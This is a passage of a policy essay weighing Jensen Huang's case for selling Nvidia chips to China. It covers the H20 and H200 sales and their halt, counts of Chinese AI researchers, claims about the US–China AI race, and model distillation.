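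Feith agrees that China will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does. He told the senators that relaxing the controls would "subsidize" this effort rather than prevent it. He also disputes that American technology wins whenever Nvidia sells a chip. Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips to train better models and build stronger cloud services, then sell those in third countries against American rivals. If an African bank rents a Chinese model running on Nvidia hardware, it uses an American chip, but an American AI developer and an American cloud company have each lost a customer. Huang treats Nvidia's gain from such a sale as a gain for the whole country.

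Huang answers that China does not depend on American chips for the uses that worry Washington. In May 2026 he said that the Chinese did not need Nvidia's chips because they had "all the chips they need", and that their supply for national security was more than ample. An army may indeed need only a small part of a country's chips, and would get them first. But his claim weakens the rest of his case, because if Chinese companies do not need Nvidia's chips, selling them some will neither make them dependent nor take much business from Huawei. Huang also told CNBC that "demand in China is quite large", which fits better with what Chinese executives have said about shortages. If demand is that large, though, the chips would add to what China can do.

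### What happened when sales reopened

The Trump administration reopened sales twice, for the H20 in the summer of 2025 and for the H200 that winter. If American controls were what protected Huawei's home market, Chinese companies should have gone back to Nvidia.

According to media reports cited by The National (2025), the Chinese government blocked imports of Nvidia's H20 chip while it investigated alleged "backdoor features" that would let outsiders compromise the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

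H200 sales started slowly. Feith noted that China had received none by April 2026, three months after the new licensing rule. Nvidia says shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July. EconoTimes, citing the company's quarterly filing, reports that Chinese restrictions had kept Nvidia from selling all the H200s its licences covered, and that it took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its financial year.

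Sales then rose. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Hopper family includes the H200. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carries the Reuters report of her remarks. That was about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A full year at that rate would bring in just under $10 billion, a fifth of Huang's estimate for the whole Chinese market.

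Chips worth $2.4 billion add a lot to China's supply of compute. At the prices implied by Allen's figures, that sum would buy 40,000 to 96,000 H200s. The Institute for Progress estimate implies that Huawei makes roughly 80,000 to 320,000 chips a quarter, all of them weaker than the H200. So in three months, with Beijing still restricting purchases, Nvidia may have added computing power equal to a large share of Huawei's output, or even more than all of it. This is the critics' best evidence that the downside of selling is immediate.

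On the same call, Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company also left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. Huang returned as chief executive later in November, but ABC News's 1 December account of the dispute reported no resumption of shipments, and the halt appears to stand.

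Kress gave no reason for the halt. The Commerce Department had announced its rule on remote access and diversion the day before. On the day of the call, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. The halt may therefore have had more to do with politics in Washington than with demand in China, and it is weak evidence of whether Chinese companies would have kept buying.

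The months before the halt are more informative because they show that Beijing's restrictions can protect Huawei's market even after Washington lifts its own. Huang's policy can therefore work only as far as the Chinese government allows. The $2.4 billion in sales also shows that Beijing did not shut Nvidia out completely, and that Chinese companies wanted an older-generation chip even though Huawei was selling its newest chips. The sales figures don't show whether Huawei lost any orders as a result.

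The best next step for the United States depends partly on why Beijing held back. Feith offered several possible explanations in June. Some officials may want to force Chinese laboratories to rely on Huawei, in which case more American licences would achieve little. Others may have been holding out for Blackwells, in which case Huang's approach could win customers only if Washington sold China much better chips. Or Chinese companies may already have been getting stronger chips through smuggling, rented computing power and purchases abroad. That would make enforcement more urgent than the choice of which chips to license.

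Huang can fairly object that this test came too late. By 2025 Chinese companies had been under the controls for almost three years, and some had already moved their programs to Huawei's chips. Washington's reversals over the H20 gave buyers good reason to expect another interruption, which came with the November halt. Perhaps Beijing was able to turn Nvidia away only because the controls had given Huawei time to improve. Steady sales from 2022 onwards might have left Huawei weaker, and the events of 2025 and 2026 don't rule that out.

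That possibility matters mainly for judging whether the Biden administration was right to impose the controls. An official deciding on an H200 licence now is doing so when Huawei already has customers, the Chinese government wants it to have more, and Chinese laboratories would start using the American chips within weeks.

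## Is China strong enough to win without American chips?

Huang thinks Chinese laboratories have a great deal to work with even without those chips. He has often said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and in November 2025 he said that China was going to win the AI race. Both claims support the first step of his argument, that China will build advanced AI with or without American chips.

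### Are half of the world's AI researchers Chinese?

Huang usually says that half of the researchers are Chinese, but in August 2025 he said that about half "are in China", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*. A Tsinghua University graduate who now works for Google in California counts under the first wording but not the second. The difference matters for policy because that person already works for an American company.

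Nobody has a full list of the world's AI researchers, so counts rely on samples. The best known is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. It covers researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2022. The conference accepted about a quarter of submissions, and MacroPolo treated these researchers as roughly the top 20% of the field. Judging origin by the country of a researcher's first degree, it found that 47% came from China, up from 29% in 2019.

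Far fewer worked in China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a commentary by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that Chinese institutions employed 28% of the authors in 2022 and American ones 42%. On these figures, Huang's estimate was nearly right for researchers who are Chinese but far too high for researchers in China.

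The newest count is The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*. It applied MacroPolo's method to the December 2025 conference, using a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers. The Economist found that China had overtaken the United States as a place of work:

| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
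| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

Half of these researchers now have a first degree from a Chinese university, so Huang's claim is right for this group if that is what he means by Chinese. His claim that half are "in China" is still too high, though much closer than it was. About 35% of the authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree, roughly as many as have an American one. Those with Chinese degrees make up about 11% of all authors in the sample, and Huang's "in China" version puts them in the wrong country.

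Other measures also put China's share below half. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body that publishes computer science research, told The Wire China (2026) that 40% of its 2025 articles had corresponding authors based in China, double the share in 2020. The data firm Digital Science does find more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined. But 47% of the Chinese group are students, compared with about 30% in the West, and the comparison leaves out countries such as India, Japan and South Korea.

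Counting NeurIPS papers may also overstate China's share of the people who build the most advanced models. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to get promoted, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little. The Economist looked at 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5, including some in marketing and design, and found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution.

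### Does China's talent strengthen the case for selling chips?

In the same August remarks, Huang argued that because China had so many researchers and most of the leading open models, it was "fairly important" for American technology companies to be able to serve the Chinese market.

Good researchers can make up for some missing chips by finding ways to do the same work with less computation. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) describes two examples. Most language models produce text one small piece at a time, but Tencent's CALM takes fewer steps by predicting a compressed form of several pieces at once. A DeepSeek model turns long texts into images, which lets it take in more text with less computation.

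China no longer needs American universities to train its AI researchers. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, studied the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers up to April 2026 and found that over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. This is good evidence for Huang's view that withholding chips will not stop Chinese AI research.

But more efficient methods don't remove the need for chips. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American companies can use them too, on many more chips. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A laboratory might have 100 promising ideas a month but only enough chips to test 20 of them. Hiring more researchers would hardly help, but enough chips for another 20 tests would double what it learns.

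China's talent can be a reason to withhold chips. If the country has plenty of skilled people but too few processors, each additional processor is worth more to it than to a country with few researchers. To argue the opposite, Huang must also assume that without American chips, these researchers will make Huawei's chips much better. That is plausible, since they would write the software those chips lack, but the number of researchers alone doesn't establish it.

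The same headcount is also a reason to recruit Chinese researchers, which strengthens the US without giving China more compute. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had undergraduate degrees from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

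The few who go back can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download. Chinese companies are looking for more people like him. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou running stands at NeurIPS to recruit graduates of American universities.

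The 87 were already established in the United States by 2019, and people who finished their studies later may choose differently. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. More Chinese researchers now stay in China from the start. Sheehan and Zhuang want the United States to offer research grants and more certainty about visas, and they describe how visa delays and suspicion of espionage have discouraged Chinese researchers. Washington could do both whether or not it keeps the chip controls.

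### "China is going to win the AI race"

Huang told the Financial Times on 5 November 2025, at the newspaper's AI conference in London, that China would win the AI race with the US. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US* excerpts the newspaper's article. Huang complained that "cynicism" was holding back the West, including the United States and Britain, and that American states might bring in 50 new regulations. He said "power is free" in China because the government subsidised electricity for technology companies.

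Relaxing export controls would do nothing about cynicism or state laws. Electricity is somewhat connected to chips, because Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's products use more power for the same work and the subsidies made them cheaper to run. Some later accounts add reasons closer to Huang's usual case. Nolan says he cited export restrictions, and Starrs and Slabaugh (2025), in *Will China win the AI race?*, say he pointed to Chinese talent and to the risk that the chip ban would spur Beijing on. But most of what he reportedly said was about American energy and regulation.

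Huang's point about regulation was also speculative. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China 'Will Win' the Global AI Race* objected that the United States had no federal AI regulation and that the Trump administration's AI plan focused on deregulation. Huang meant rules that states might pass, but he did not say how those rules would slow the training of advanced models.

Within hours, Nvidia issued a statement from Huang saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was vital for America to win "by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". A week earlier, at an Nvidia conference in Washington, he had said that America could lose the race but was "well ahead today".

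Huang later objected that the headlines had dropped his account of AI as five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Each layer depends on those below it. A power station powers the chips, the chips fill a data centre, the data centre trains and runs a model, and a hospital or bank uses that model in an application. A country can lead in one layer and trail in another, so a single verdict on the race leaves out these differences.

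Huang compared the two countries at each layer of AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in late 2025. He said China was ahead in energy, in the speed of building data centres and in open models, while the United States was about six months ahead in the best models. Fortune (2025) reports that he called Nvidia "generations ahead" in chips, but warned that anyone who thought China couldn't manufacture was "missing a big idea". He was worried about applications because he thought the Chinese public was much more optimistic about AI than the American public.

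Huang's forecast changed across these versions from a flat prediction of a Chinese victory to a narrow American lead, and then to a mixed result that depended on the layer. In his written statement to the Senate in December 2026, he made no prediction and said that America "must win the global AI competition". The versions don't strictly contradict each other, since a country can be behind today and still win later. But "nanoseconds" is a figure of speech, so no measurement could show it to be wrong.

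His policy advice stayed the same throughout. Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* notes that he had long used the "nanoseconds" line to argue that Nvidia should be allowed to sell in China. He drew the same conclusion when he said America was well ahead. If selling chips is right whether China is winning, level or behind, the state of the race can't be the main reason to sell them.

The five-layer account is the most accurate version, but it also helps Huang's critics. By his own description, America's lead is largest in the chip layer, and the layers above need chips. A government that wanted to slow China down would restrict that layer.

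### The race in late 2026

Chinese models are close behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of four to 14 months. In December 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang's estimate of six months was therefore reasonable, and much more informative than his claim that China was "nanoseconds" behind.

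A lag in months can mislead in two ways. When progress speeds up, a model seven months behind is further behind in ability than it would have been in a slower year. The comparison also covers only released models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, but they tend to release their best work quickly.

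China is strongest in open models. Nolan cites a report by the investment firm a16z that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in downloads by late 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang found many American start-ups building on Kimi and on Alibaba's Qwen because they performed well and cost little. A year later, larger companies were using Chinese models too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs consider this a security risk.

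Electricity is China's other clear advantage. The country generates more than twice as much as the United States, and Huang said in Washington that its capacity was growing "straight up" while America's was nearly flat. American companies are already short of power. Microsoft said in late 2025 that it had AI chips "sitting in inventory" because it could not find enough electricity to run them.

This gives Huang a reasonable reply to the charge that every chip sold to China is one fewer for America, because an American company gains nothing from a chip it can't power. But the chip would still add to Chinese compute, since China has the electricity to run it. Cheap electricity also makes Huawei's less efficient chips more practical, but it doesn't increase the number Huawei can make. By the earlier estimates of Huawei's output, China remains far short of American compute.

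Officials and developers disagree about how much of China's progress comes from copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

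If the American official is right, the small gap is weaker evidence of China's independent strength than Huang suggests. Laboratories that learn from American models can stay close behind them but would find it harder to overtake them. Chip controls would also be a poor remedy, because distillation needs relatively few chips, and the United States would do better to restrict access to its models. If the developers are right, Chinese researchers have achieved more on their own, and Huang's respect for them is more justified.

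We can't tell from either account how China would do without American chips, because Chinese developers have never had to work without them. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1, which startled American rivals in January 2025, on Nvidia's H800s. Chinese companies have since used smuggled chips, licensed H20s and H200s, and rented machines abroad. According to Hendrix, Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, cited reports at the December hearing that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work. China's seven-month lag therefore reflects its access to American chips.

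### Winning developers

Huang's claims about Chinese strength have the same problem as his remark that China had all the chips it needed. If China can nearly match the United States without American chips, withholding them does China little harm, but selling them gives Washington little control over China. If China does need the chips, selling them helps it catch up.

China could probably do without American chips, but at a high cost, and would probably prefer to buy them while they are available. If so, sales would give the US some influence, and controls would delay China somewhat. Policymakers would still have to compare the size of these two effects, and Huang's claims about researchers and the AI race don't measure either.

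His better answer is that the goal was always to have developers build on American technology, not to control China. Fortune (2025) reports that in May 2025 he stressed that it was important for China's AI developers to work on Nvidia's systems "or at least on American technology". The November statement and the first of his principles for the Senate make the same point. On this view, America can benefit from sales to China even if China never depends on America, as long as Chinese programmers stay on the American technology stack.

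Huang wants the United States to win 80% of the global AI market. Measured by revenue, it could probably do that without China. He put the Chinese market at $50 billion in 2025, while Nvidia's data-centre sales are now running at about $430 billion a year. Even if the Chinese market has doubled since his estimate, it would be less than a fifth of the two combined. China is much harder to leave out when the measure is people, because it employs 37% of the leading researchers in the NeurIPS count and produces most of the best open models, which programmers elsewhere adopt.

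Chinese developers' choice of chips could also affect other countries through open models. If Moonshot and Alibaba designed their models for Huawei's processors first, a company in Brazil might find that Moonshot's Kimi ran best on Huawei's machines. Selling Nvidia chips in China would make that less likely, because Chinese developers would keep designing for Nvidia's hardware.

But a downloaded model doesn't have to run on the chips its maker uses. Programmers can adapt it to different processors, and developers who want foreign users have good reason to make their models run well on Nvidia's chips, which most of those users have. The American companies that have adopted Kimi and Qwen run them on American hardware. China has become the leading supplier of open models under export controls, but so far that has brought Huawei few customers abroad.
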